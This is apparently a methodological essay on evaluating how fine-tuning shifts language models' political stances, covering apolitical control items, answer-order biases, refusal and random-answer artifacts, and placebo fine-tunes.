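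To find out what these neurons do, the researchers recorded the neurons' activations in a right-leaning fine-tune and inserted them into the base model as it answered. In Llama-3.1-8B, inserting the activations of the general neurons moved answers to the right across topics, while inserting those of the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own topic. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Zhang and colleagues place both types in the middle and later layers. If they are right, training on crime changes answers about taxes because it adjusts neurons that affect both.

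GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as left (−1) or right (+1), and a model's stance on a topic was the average. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on right-leaning answers about one topic, its stance on the other five shifted by 0.50 to 0.85 (root mean square), depending on the training topic, which is large on a scale only 2 points wide. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the average shift from 0.63 to 0.42, while with randomly chosen neurons frozen it was 0.69. Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction as 20%, which is the drop in points on the scale, but the relative reduction is about a third.

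Because the study had no apolitical items, it can't rule out that random answering produced some of its results. Its measure of spread is a root mean square, which ignores direction and so can also reflect a model that has started to answer at random. Llama-3.1-8B begins well to the left, at −0.78 on both race and the economy. If fine-tuning made the judge's labels random on every off-topic question, the five averages would all go to zero. Based on the base model's published scores, the resulting spread would be between 0.49 and 0.59, depending on the training topic. The fine-tunes on race, gender and science produced 0.52, 0.50 and 0.55, so randomness alone could account for shifts of that size, but not for the 0.85 from the fine-tune on crime.

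The general political neurons may likewise be ones that differ a lot between any two fine-tunes, whatever the data. Comparing two models trained on opposite opinions about table shapes would show whether these neurons are specific to politics.

It is also hard to tell which items in the data are off-topic. The paper's example of a crime question is whether the criminal justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people. Training on such questions exposes a model to plenty of material about race, even though the data set lists race as a separate topic. Topic labels are therefore not enough, and the researcher has to search the training examples for the subject of each test item and read the close matches.

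### Why tastes can fail as controls

Questions about food or music may not be apolitical, because language models learn from human writing and people's tastes are correlated with their politics. *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (DellaPosta, Shi and Macy, 2015) examined 22,572 correlations in a long-running American survey and found many links between lifestyle and ideology. Demographic differences alone could not explain most of them. *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (2022) describes a study of Twitter follows that found political sorting among followers of music, film, sport, vehicle, and food and drink accounts, and some evidence for stereotypes such as the liberal who likes Teslas.

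The latte is a good example of a political association that is easy to miss. In a national survey with about 1,050 coffee drinkers, *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* (Mutz and Rao, 2018) found that 16% of liberals preferred lattes, compared with 9% of conservatives. Nationalism explained the difference. When Mutz and Rao controlled for whether people thought American culture superior, the coefficient for liberalism fell from 0.08 to 0.01 and was no longer significant. They suggest that conservatives avoid the drink because its name sounds foreign. Living nearer to coffee shops, earning more and being a woman also predicted latte drinking, but none of these explained the political difference.

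A fine-tune that made a model more nationalistic could therefore lower its rating of lattes, and the researcher would mistake a consequence of the new stance for an artifact. Graham and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economic opinions. Its answers about food and vacation planning also changed, although a separate negative control did not follow the pattern.

Science and health are riskier sources of control items than sports or music, because what people write about them reveals more about their politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), GPT-4o predicted people's politics from what they had written on a single subject. On a debating website, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.74 for religion, 0.70 for science and 0.69 for health, and lower for sports, music, fashion and movies. The ranking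 of subjects was similar on Reddit. The safest subjects are probably those that nobody uses to signal who they are, such as the arrangement of a warehouse.

### Writing and testing the items

The easiest way to write an apolitical item is to start from a political one and change only its subject. Eggers and colleagues explain that, in general, the change should remove the real effect while keeping every feature that could produce the bias. The control should therefore have the same grammatical pattern, answer options and approximate length as its political partner. The researcher should also use the same prompt, number of repetitions and judge for both.

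An apolitical statement has no left or right, so its scoring can follow that of the political statement it is paired with. If agreement with the political statement counts as right-wing, agreement with the control counts as positive, and if the political statement is reverse-keyed, so is the control. An agreement bias then affects both total scores in the same way. If the political battery had more items keyed in one direction but the controls were balanced, the bias would cancel out in the control score and remain in the political score. The change in raw agreement with the controls is also worth reporting, because the bias doesn't cancel out in that measure.

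Control items should also be chosen by how the base model answers them. An item can't show a rise in agreement if the base model already agrees with it as strongly as possible, and random answering doesn't change the average of an item at the exact midpoint. Most controls should therefore lie between the midpoint and the ends of the scale, with some on each side. If many of the political items are near an end, a few controls should be there too.

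The average answer to a control item isn't enough to judge how readily fine-tuning could shift it. If a model is nearly certain of a 5, as Terry's base model was of most of its answers, a nudge from fine-tuning may not change its answer. The researcher should look at the whole distribution of answers and prefer controls on which the base model is about as certain as it is on the political items.

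The subject must also be absent from the training data. Questions about favorite teams, for instance, would be poor controls for a model fine-tuned on sports.

People from both political sides should then rate the draft items. For each one, they can say how they would respond and whether they expect people on the left or the right to agree more. The second answer is important because small pilots often miss real differences in taste. A pilot would need about 350 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 16% and 9% for lattes. A stereotype is much easier to detect, since most raters will know it, and it is probably in the model's training data too. An item should be dropped if either side tends to associate it with a political camp.

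Researchers can run a similar test on the base model. If its answer to an item changes when the user claims to be a conservative or a progressive, the model associates the item with politics, even if human raters consider it apolitical.

Researchers must choose the control items before anyone sees the treated model's answers. Eggers and colleagues describe the temptation of "null-hacking", in which researchers adjust or selectively report placebo tests until nothing significant remains. Removing control items because the model's answers to them changed would have the same effect. Preregistering the list of items prevents this, and so does stating in advance how large a change in the answers will still count as no change. An equivalence test, which tests for the absence of a meaningful difference, also requires this limit.

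### One political statement and three controls

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on right-wing answers about immigration and tests it before and after with the off-topic statement "Cities should spend more on buses than on roads." The model rates the statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and agreement counts as left-wing. If the average rating falls from 3.4 to 2.8, the model appears to have shifted 0.6 points to the right. The researcher could use three apolitical statements as controls.

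| Control | Base average | What a fall would suggest | What it misses if it stays put |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taste: "Round tables look better than square ones." | 3.2 | The model endorses fewer opinions of any kind, or has gone back to denying that it has any | Changes in how it treats recommendations |
| Plain fact: "The Danube is longer than the Rhine." | 4.9 | The model answers partly at random, or avoids the end of the scale | A greater readiness to agree, and any change limited to opinions |
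| Practical choice: "Warehouses should label their shelves with letters instead of numbers." | 3.3 | The model resists recommendations, or disagrees more in general | Changes limited to controversial subjects |

If agreement falls by about 0.6 on both the taste and practical statements but barely changes on the factual one, a new tendency to disagree probably explains the political result. Opposite statements can confirm this. If the model also agrees less that square tables look better than round ones, it disagrees more in general. If it agrees more, its preference has changed, and the researcher should find out whether the training data or a cultural association could be responsible.

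A large fall on the fact alone is a reason to examine the political result more closely, because the political shift can be larger than it looks. For example, the fact might drop from 4.9 to about 4.0 while the other two controls fall by only 0.1. Random answering 45% of the time would produce this pattern, since random ratings average 3. It would also lower the political statement, but only from 3.4 to 3.2, because 3.4 is already close to the middle. That leaves 0.4 of the fall to 2.8 unexplained. If the other 55% of answers reflect a position, that position must be about 2.6 for the overall average to be 2.8. The shift in those answers is then nearly 0.8, compared with 0.6 in the overall average.

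A fall on the practical statement alone is the hardest case to interpret. The model may have become less likely to agree with any statement containing "should", which would be an artifact. Or right-wing training data might have made it more likely to disagree with telling organizations what to do, which could be part of its new politics. Rewriting both statements without "should" helps to separate these explanations. The control could become "Letters are more useful than numbers for labelling warehouse shelves", and the political item could become "Buses are a better use of city money than roads". If the shift on the control then disappears but the political shift remains, the word probably did not cause the political shift.

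Some artifacts can still occur when all three controls show no change. A model that has become more sycophantic toward users who seem conservative will change its answer about buses but should not change its answer about tables. A model that has started refusing only political questions will also leave the controls unchanged, because it still answers apolitical questions as the base model did. The mirrored-user test checks for the first artifact, and a separate count of refusals checks for the second.

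### False reassurance from insensitive controls

Responses to a control item can stay the same after fine-tuning because there is no artifact or because they couldn't have changed. The fact about the Danube shows how easily the second happens. Suppose a model answers only "agree" or "disagree", and fine-tuning multiplies its odds of agreeing with any statement by 1.65. How much its probability of agreeing changes depends heavily on what that probability was in the base model.

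| Base model agrees | Fine-tuned model agrees | Rise in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 80% | 87% | 7 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 |

If the political statements start near 50% and the controls near 99%, the political score rises by 12 points while the controls seem unaffected. The researcher would conclude that the model has changed its views, although its tendency to agree changed equally for both sets of items.

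Having too few control items causes a similar problem. Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what a passed test is worth. The odds that the analysis is sound, compared with the odds that it suffers from the artifact, go up by the factor

(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁),

where p₀ is the probability that a sound analysis fails the test and p₁ is the probability that a biased one does. Suppose an artifact raises the controls by 0.3 points on average, and the shifts of individual items vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.6. At the usual 5% significance level, five control items would detect the artifact only about 20% of the time, and 40 items would detect it about 88% of the time. Passing the test with five items multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which is hardly any evidence. With 40 items, the factor is about 8.

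Researchers also go wrong when they compare the significance levels of the political and control shifts instead of testing the difference between them. If the political items shift by 0.40 and the controls by 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.15, only the political shift is significant. But the difference between the shifts is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.21, so the data are compatible with the same artifact having moved both.

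Averaging can also hide shifts. Bots and colleagues point out that two biases in opposite directions may produce a null result, and that pooling several controls can suggest there is no bias when individual controls indicate there is. If the taste items rise by 0.5 and the practical ones fall by 0.5, the mean shift is zero even though the model has changed considerably. Reporting the shift for each type of control prevents this.

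Before using the controls, an evaluator can check their sensitivity by creating an artifact on purpose, such as by replacing 30% of the base model's recorded answers with random ones or instructing the base model to agree a little more readily with whatever it reads. If the control scores don't change, the controls won't reveal the same problem in a fine-tuned model, and the evaluator needs more items or items with different base answers.

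## Checking that the model can still take the test

Using any item in a battery, political or apolitical, assumes that the model's answer depends on the question's content and that the answer comes in a form the researcher can score. Fine-tuning can make either assumption false, and the resulting scores will still look like stances.

### Preferences for positions and labels

Models answering multiple-choice questions often favor certain positions in the list or certain labels, such as A or 1, whatever the options say. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the literature and concludes that the size of this bias is well established but its direction is not. Some researchers found a preference for the last option, and others found a preference for the letter A that remained after they shuffled the options. In one experiment, GPT-4 picked the same position up to 92% of the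 time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the bias.

Answer letters seem to matter more than answer positions, but not equally for every model. Removing the letters reduced the variation in GPT-3.5's accuracy across answer options from 5.5 to 1.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, it only fell from 28.7 to 13.7.

A bias that fine-tuning does not change mostly cancels when the researcher subtracts the base model's score. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. Reversing the answer scale of survey questions changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.8 points on a five-point scale). The effect did not differ systematically between fine-tuned models and models with a persona in the prompt, so the study attributes it to the base model they share. An inherited bias may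 still not cancel completely. The order of the options barely affects a base model that is almost certain of its answer, but the same bias has more influence if fine-tuning makes the model less certain.

The usual check is to reverse the scale. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), for instance, keeps the number labels in place and reverses the wording next to them. This can show that a bias exists, but not whether the model prefers the top of the list or the number 1, because the number 1 is at the top in both versions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* separates the two by also reversing the labels, which gives four arrangements.

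| Arrangement | Top of the list | A model that always picks the top answers | A model that always picks "A" answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Original | A: strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| 2. Wording reversed | A: strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| 3. Letters reversed | D: strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| 4. Both reversed | D: strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

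If y₁ to y₄ are the average agreement scores in the four arrangements, both preferences follow from simple differences:

preference for the top = [(y₂ + y₄) − (y₁ + y₃)]/4

preference for early letters = [(y₂ + y₃) − (y₁ + y₄)]/4.

Suppose a base model averages 2.3, 2.9, 2.5 and 2.7 on a four-point scale across four arrangements of the answer options. Its preference for the top option moves the score by 0.2 points, its preference for early letters moves it by 0.1, and its score without either preference is the overall average, 2.6. If fine-tuning raises the top-option preference to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the score in the original arrangement drops from 2.3 to 2.0. A researcher using only that arrangement would report a shift of 0.3 points, while the average over all four stays at 2.6.

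The distortion can be much larger. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", gets a social score of 4.36 on the Political Compass Test. The study describes this score as authoritarian, but constant disagreement should count as libertarian, because agreement is the conservative answer to most of the social statements. Either way, the score comes entirely from the order of the options.

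After averaging over the arrangements, a model that only follows positions or letters scores exactly at the center, and so does a model that guesses, so a central score is not evidence of centrism. Averaging does not change the score of a model that agrees with everything, so the test still needs reverse-keyed items for that case.

Reversing a five-point scale also leaves the middle option in the middle. Rotating the options, so that each one appears in every position, would reveal a preference for the middle position, but it scrambles the order of the scale, which could confuse the model. Options with no natural order, such as support, oppose, neutral and not sure, can be rotated without this problem. *QSTN* (2025), a toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, can shuffle or reverse options, change the labelling scheme and remove the "don't know" option.

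### The first token and the written answer

Many evaluations, including Terry's, read token probabilities instead of letting the model write an answer. Rescaling the probabilities of the valid labels to sum to one takes little compute and avoids sampling noise, but it hides the total probability the model gave to those labels.

For example, a base model might put 98% of its probability on the four labels. After fine-tuning, the labels might get only 10%, with 7 percentage points on the two "agree" options. Most of the other 90% might go to "I" and "As", which open replies such as "I can't take a side". Rescaling the label probabilities to sum to 100% would then show 70% agreement, even though nine out of ten written replies would choose no option.

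*My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token's probabilities often did not match the written answers of instruction-tuned models. The first-token method was also more sensitive to prompt format and showed stronger preferences for particular options. The paper warns against relying on it, especially for sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the questions. The two methods were about equally robust only for a Mistral model, whose first tokens matched its written answers.

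These studies tested models that are now old, but the check is easy to repeat for any fine-tune. The researcher reports the total probability on valid labels before rescaling, has the original and fine-tuned models write out answers to a sample of the items, and counts how often each model's first token agrees with its written answer. If agreement drops after fine-tuning, part of any shift in the token probabilities may not appear in the answers users would see.

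### Forced choices and free text

Even when a model writes out its answer, it may choose an option only because the prompt forces it to. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test and found that 10 used prompts meant to force a choice between its four options. They then tested ten chat models without the forcing instruction. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave them for only 75.8% of the statements. Of 100 invalid replies they read, 95 included a disclaimer about having no opinions and 63 argued for both sides, but only 6 refused outright to answer.

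Forcing an answer worked on some models but not others. Both GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers, however strongly the prompt was worded. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction but stopped when the prompt included a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job. A fine-tune that changes how a model responds to such instructions will also change which answers enter the score.

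Röttger and colleagues also found that small changes in wording mattered. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. A researcher who compares two models under a single wording therefore can't tell whether they differ in position or in how they respond to that wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a later paper, samples 300 combinations of language, instructions, labels, option order and other prompt features for each model and persona, and reports the average. Changing the language alone often shifted the results by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

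In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Mistral write opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts that took a clear stance on the statements. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The researchers describe the free-text answers as generally more right-leaning and libertarian.

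Most of that difference could come from a lower rate of agreement. Their percentages imply that 11 of GPT-3.5's 13 changes on the social axis were libertarian, as were 9 of Mistral's 13. In Törnberg and Schimmel's coding of the test, agreement is the conservative answer to 25 of 35 social statements, so disagreeing more often regardless of content would make about 71% of the changes libertarian, or 9 out of 13. On the economic axis, where agreement is the right-wing answer to about half the statements, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10 changes were to the right. With so few changes, those splits could easily arise by chance.

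Multiple-choice and free-text stances still disagree in recent work. Osman and colleagues compared them on 2,000 cases answered by Gemma-3-12B, using five multiple-choice questions about each politician's post. They kept the 1,460 cases in which at least four of the five answers agreed. Even then, the multiple-choice stance matched the stance of a written reply only 59.8% of the time, and that of a quote comment 55.4%. Two annotators examined 30 cases of disagreement and found 22 instances of weak or qualified stances, which are hard to categorize, and only three errors by the LLM judge.

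*Navigating the digital spectrum* tested a compromise in which the model first writes an answer and then picks the option that matches it. The option agreed with the stance stated at the end of the text in 95% of the cases where both were clear, but in only 75% for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model. Compared with direct multiple choice, writing first moved the economic score by −0.65 on average and the social score by −0.72, but the uncertainty intervals included zero. The differences from direct multiple choice were larger when Qwen models reasoned before answering, at −1.91 and −1.54. These comparisons used only 12 matching prompts per model, so they are better evidence that the formats differ than of how much they differ.

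To check a fine-tune, the researcher can test the model before and after training in both multiple-choice and free-text formats, then compare how far the scores shift in each. The two formats may give the same model different scores, which is fine if the gap stays constant. If the multiple-choice score moves by half a point and the written answers don't move, format drift is a likelier explanation than a change in stance. *Framing the Narrative* uses free text alongside its five-point scale partly because written answers don't force a choice between agreeing and disagreeing.

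### Counting unusable answers

The valid-answer rate is the share of prompts that yield an answer the scoring rule can use. Researchers should report it for each model, because a score computed from 95% of the prompts is hard to compare with one computed from 60%. Discarding incomplete runs, as Kamal and colleagues did, keeps the remaining scores comparable item by item but hides which questions caused the failures.

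It also helps to record why an answer was unusable, because a model that can't follow the format needs a different prompt or a more tolerant parser, while a refusal is a result to report. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, models with only pre-training gave far more invalid answers than instruction-tuned models, since they had never learned to return just an option number. A few of the instruction-tuned models' invalid answers were refusals, for example to make a hiring decision.

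The program that finds refusals needs testing too. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, searched for phrases such as "I can't" in answers to 360 prompts about people from the United States and North Korea. The first version of their search found 71 refusals but missed 20 others because they used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 concerned North Koreans, so the error lowered the ratio of the two groups' refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. A fine-tune that changes how a model phrases its refusals could cause the same kind of error in a before-and-after comparison.

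### When refusals look like neutrality

When refusals count as 0 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), a model's overall score is the share of items it answers multiplied by its average score on those items. If the base model answers 20% of the items with an average of −0.8 and the treated model answers 90% with the same average, the overall score moves from −0.16 to −0.72, an apparent shift of −0.56.

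A change in position can occur at the same time. The apparent shift then splits exactly into two parts,

shift = ā × (change in s) + s̄ × (change in a),

where ā and s̄ are the averages of the two models' values. Suppose the treated model's answers also become more moderate, from −0.8 to −0.6. Its score is 0.9 × −0.6 = −0.54, so it still appears to have moved left by 0.38. The change in position contributes 0.55 × 0.2 = +0.11, and the change in the answer rate contributes −0.7 × 0.7 = −0.49. A rightward change in the answers looks like a leftward shift.

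Leaving refusals out creates a different problem, because the two averages may then cover different questions. For example, the base model might answer 20 of 100 items, all at −0.8, while the treated model gives the same answers to those 20 and also answers 70 others at −0.3.

| Treatment of refusals | Base model | Treated model | Apparent shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scored as 0 | −0.16 | −0.37 | −0.21 (left) |
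| Left out | −0.80 | −0.41 | +0.39 (right) |
| Only items that both models answer | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, but it uses only 20 items that the base model answered, and these may not be typical. The data don't show how the base model would have answered the other 70. A researcher should therefore report how many items both models answered and what those items were about. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares answers to paired questions about international conflicts, likewise recalculates its bias score on the pairs where neither answer refuses or rejects the premise.

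*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Barmettler gave 72 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, replaced missing answers with the neutral midpoint, and excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. The overall leftward lean persisted whatever value he used for the missing answers. The results of a second test, on real Swiss referendums, were more sensitive to how refusals were treated. When questioned in Romansh, a Mistral model refused 42% of the questions and voted yes in 82% of the answers it gave. Counting the refusals as "no" would lower the yes share to about 48%.

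The refusal rate can also depend on details of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions in German when Barmettler supplied only a short summary, and 13% when he supplied the full text. A fine-tune that changes how a model reacts to prompt length could therefore change its refusal rate, and so its score.

Refusals can carry political information. According to *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku refused to estimate public opinion of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump. In 18% of the question pairs in *Poli-Bias*, Qwen3.5-122B fully refused one version but not the other. If fine-tuning makes a model refuse questions with right-wing premises but still answer left-wing ones, treating the refusals only as missing data would discard a real political change. Evaluators should therefore report refusal rates separately for each political direction of the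 items.

An LLM judge that sees one reply at a time is unlikely to notice that a model refuses prompts about one group more often. Kashif and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans in one of their data sets. They passed the refusals to seven automatic bias detectors, including four LLM judges, and none identified the difference. The judges that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so including the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer. They recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group next to the bias of the answers, with a third category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. In political tests, that category would include replies in which the model says it has no opinions and then gives one.

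Giving the model an explicit way to abstain makes refusals easier to count. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, found that adding options such as "prefer not to answer" rarely changed the models' other preferences by more than 5 percentage points. It also found that a model's abstention rate was a poor guide to its bias, so a fine-tune that raises the abstention rate may not have made the model more even-handed.

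Fine-tuning can raise or lower the answer rate. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for political consistency lowered refusals from 4% to 0%. Osman and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models chose "neutral" more often than the versions with only pre-training. For Gemma-3-12B, the share was 22.1% with instruction tuning and 3.1% without it. More neutral answers pull the average toward the middle of the scale, just as refusals do, so the results should also include the share of neutral answers.

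### Modelling refusal and leaning separately

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model that separates refusing to answer from leaning politically. They fine-tuned a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B. These four models and the two originals then gave free-text responses to 105 political statements, 105 times each. Another language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

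The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the traits of respondents and the properties of questions together. In the first stage, the probability that a model avoids answering item i is

P(avoid) = exp[αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)] / (1 + exp[αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)]).

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid political questions, βᵢ is the value of θ at which it would avoid item i half the time, and αᵢ is how sharply the item separates avoidant models from the others. With αᵢ = 1, a model whose θ is 3 points below βᵢ avoids the item about 5% of the time.

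The second stage estimates a separate left–right score using only the responses that take a position, so refusals don't pull the score towards the center. The thresholds between levels of agreement can differ from item to item. Because this stage accounts for differences between items, it can compare language models that answered different questions, provided the items work the same way for all of them.

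| Model | Responses that avoid answering |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, original | 92.55% |
| GPT-3.5, liberal | 0.42% |
| GPT-3.5, conservative | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 55.02% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, liberal | 3.54% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, conservative | 12.56% |

The liberal GPT-3.5 answered 99.6% of the time and the original 7.5%, so if refusals counted as zero, the liberal model would appear about 13 times as partisan even if the two models' answers leaned equally far. The fall in avoidance can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because Wachter and colleagues also gave the partisan models system prompts telling them to reflect left-wing or conservative values, while telling the originals only that they were conversational assistants. Running the originals with the partisan prompts would have separated the two effects.

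Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are less ideological than earlier studies suggested. The evidence on avoidance is strong for these two models, but the original GPT-3.5's political leaning is much less certain, because it was estimated from the small share of responses in which the model took a position, and the items' properties were estimated from only six models. A researcher comparing two models has too little data for this method. They can still apply the same idea by reporting the refusal rate and the average stance of the answers separately and, like Timoneda, testing whether each changes with the user's stated identity.

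### Random answers look like moderation

A model that answers every question in the right format may still have lost some of its ability to understand them. In the simplest case, a share λ of its answers becomes random and the rest stay as they were. If s is the original average and m is the average of a random answer, the expected score is

(1 − λ)s + λm.

On a five-point scale, the average random answer, m, is 3. A model that starts at 2.0 and then answers at random 30% of the time scores 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3, so it appears to have become 0.3 points more moderate.

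Reverse-keyed items don't reveal whether fine-tuning has made a model answer some items at random. A base model without agreement bias that averages 2.0 on the forward items averages 4.0 on the reverse-keyed ones. If the fine-tuned model answers some items at random, these averages might move to 2.3 and 3.7. The formulas then give a position of 3 + (2.3 − 3.7)/2 = 2.3 and an agreement bias of (2.3 + 3.7)/2 − 3 = 0. A real change of position from 2.0 to 2.3 would give the same results.

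Factual questions in the same five-option format do reveal it, because a random answer is right only 20% of the time. If the base model gets 95% right, the accuracy after fine-tuning should be 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20% = 72.5%. The calculation also works backwards:

λ = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 20%).

A fall from 95% to 72.5% gives λ = 22.5/75 = 0.3, and the researcher can recover the original position as (2.3 − 0.3 × 3)/0.7 = 2.0. The estimate needs a fair number of questions, since the standard error of λ is about 0.09 with 50 questions and about 0.05 with 200.

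This correction assumes that the model answers at random equally often on political and factual questions, and that its random answers are spread evenly over the options. A damaged model might default to the letter A or the middle option. Its factual accuracy would still drop, but m would no longer be 3, so the researcher should first check which options the model picks when it is wrong. The factual questions should be easy enough for the base model to answer almost all of them correctly, and the right answers should be spread evenly over the positions.

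The pattern of political answers can also help distinguish real moderation from random answering. *Navigating the digital spectrum* measures how often a model's most likely answer is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" and how often it points to the left. Both figures are 50% for a model that guesses. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to adopt a centrist persona, its answers to economic statements became much milder but mostly kept their direction. The last row of the table applies the random-answer formula to the same starting values.

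| Gemma 3 27B, economic statements | Outer options | Answers pointing left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No persona | 61% | 71% |
| Centrist persona | 21% | 64% |
| Predicted if 30% of answers were random | 58% | 65% |

The share of answers pointing left falls by about the same amount under the centrist persona as with random answering, so it can't distinguish the two. The share of outer options can, because it drops sharply under the persona but barely changes with random answering. The smallest Gemma model chose outer options for 79% of the economic statements but pointed left on exactly half of them, so its central score came from strong answers that canceled out, not from moderate ones.

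### Why a mathematics benchmark can miss the damage

Researchers often check a fine-tuned model's abilities with a benchmark such as GSM8K, in which the model writes out solutions to math word problems. A stable score suggests that the model can still do arithmetic and follow a chain of steps. But GSM8K has no answer options, so the score is little evidence that the model can still match an option's content to its letter, a skill that every answer on a political questionnaire may depend on. The questionnaire also limits the model to a one-token answer, whereas a written solution gives it room to correct a mistake. A GSM8K score also doesn't show whether the model contradicts itself on other subjects. In Graham and colleagues' tests, the fine-tunes that contradicted themselves mostly kept their GSM8K scores.

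Damage can be limited to multiple choice. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to match American survey opinions. The training data contained 70% of a set of 1,506 questions, along with the percentage of respondents who chose each option. Jo trained the model to give each answer letter the matching probability, so if 54% of people chose A, the model should give A a probability of 54%.

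The fine-tune succeeded at its own task, reducing the average distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13 on unseen questions. But accuracy fell on almost all of the 15 MMLU subjects that Jo reports, and entropy rose on almost all of them. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, so a rise means the model became less certain. Jo also had the original and fine-tuned models each answer eight open questions 100 times, on topics such as the scientific method, the death penalty and universal healthcare. Jo saw no difference between their responses, so a check that used only free text would have missed the decline.

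Jo suggests that training on answer letters confused the model about letters in general. The higher entropy alone could carry over from training, which taught the model to spread its probability. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain this way, because Jo counted the most probable letter as the answer, and flattening all the probabilities equally would leave the same letter on top. The options' ranking by probability must therefore have changed on some questions.

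This distinction affects how a factual check should be scored. Suppose a fine-tune lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to 60% and spreads the remainder evenly. The most probable answer is still right, so accuracy as Jo measures it doesn't change. But a political score that averages over the probabilities, or over sampled answers, will move towards the middle. The factual questions should therefore use the same scoring as the political ones, in this case by recording the probability of the right answer.

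Loss of certainty may also explain part of Jo's results on topics outside the training data. Jo fine-tuned separate models on survey questions about one topic each, such as politics, religion or technology, and tested them on the others. In almost every case, the answers moved closer to public opinion. Some of the largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID, which suggests that related opinions generalize. But when Jo flattened the original model's probabilities, using a single setting for all questions, the average distance from public opinion fell from 0.22 to 0.17, over half of the improvement from fine-tuning. A fine-tune that only made the model less certain would therefore also appear to have learned opinions on topics it wasn't trained on. Comparing the topic-specific models with the flattened original would have shown how much they improved beyond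 the effect of flattening.

A second fine-tune had nearly the opposite effects. Jo trained the same small model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular short answers to questions. This model became more accurate and more certain on MMLU, but its free text got worse. It cut off about a third of its short stories and consistently told the first line of a joke without the punchline, probably because the training had taught it to stop after a few words. A multiple-choice knowledge test alone would have missed these problems. If the political battery includes essays or conversational replies, its capability check has to include written answers of similar length.

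## Building a placebo fine-tune

A model fine-tuned on political data differs from its base model both because it has learned from political content and because it has gone through more training. Format checks and factual questions catch only the side effects of training that somebody thought to look for. A placebo fine-tune trains the same base model in the same way on data without a political signal, so it can also catch unforeseen side effects.

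Comparing the treated model with the base model gives only a sum:

treated model's shift = effect of political content + effect of being fine-tuned.

The placebo model's shift estimates the side effect of fine-tuning. If the treated model moves 0.5 points to the right and the placebo model moves 0.3, the political content accounts for about 0.2. Without the placebo, there would be no way to tell how much of the 0.5 came from the content and how much from the side effect.

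The subtraction works only if fine-tuning itself has the same effect on both models. The effects of whatever the two data sets share cancel, while the effects of any other differences remain in the net shift and look like effects of politics. The data sets can also share too much. If the political and placebo texts are equally angry, any political effect of the anger cancels too. That suits a researcher who wants to measure the effect of the arguments, but not a company that wants to know how the whole data set will affect its chatbot.

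### What to match

Both data sets should have the same number of examples and about the same number of answer tokens (word fragments), since models are often trained only on the answers. If the batch size and number of passes over the data also match, the two models will take the same number of training steps.

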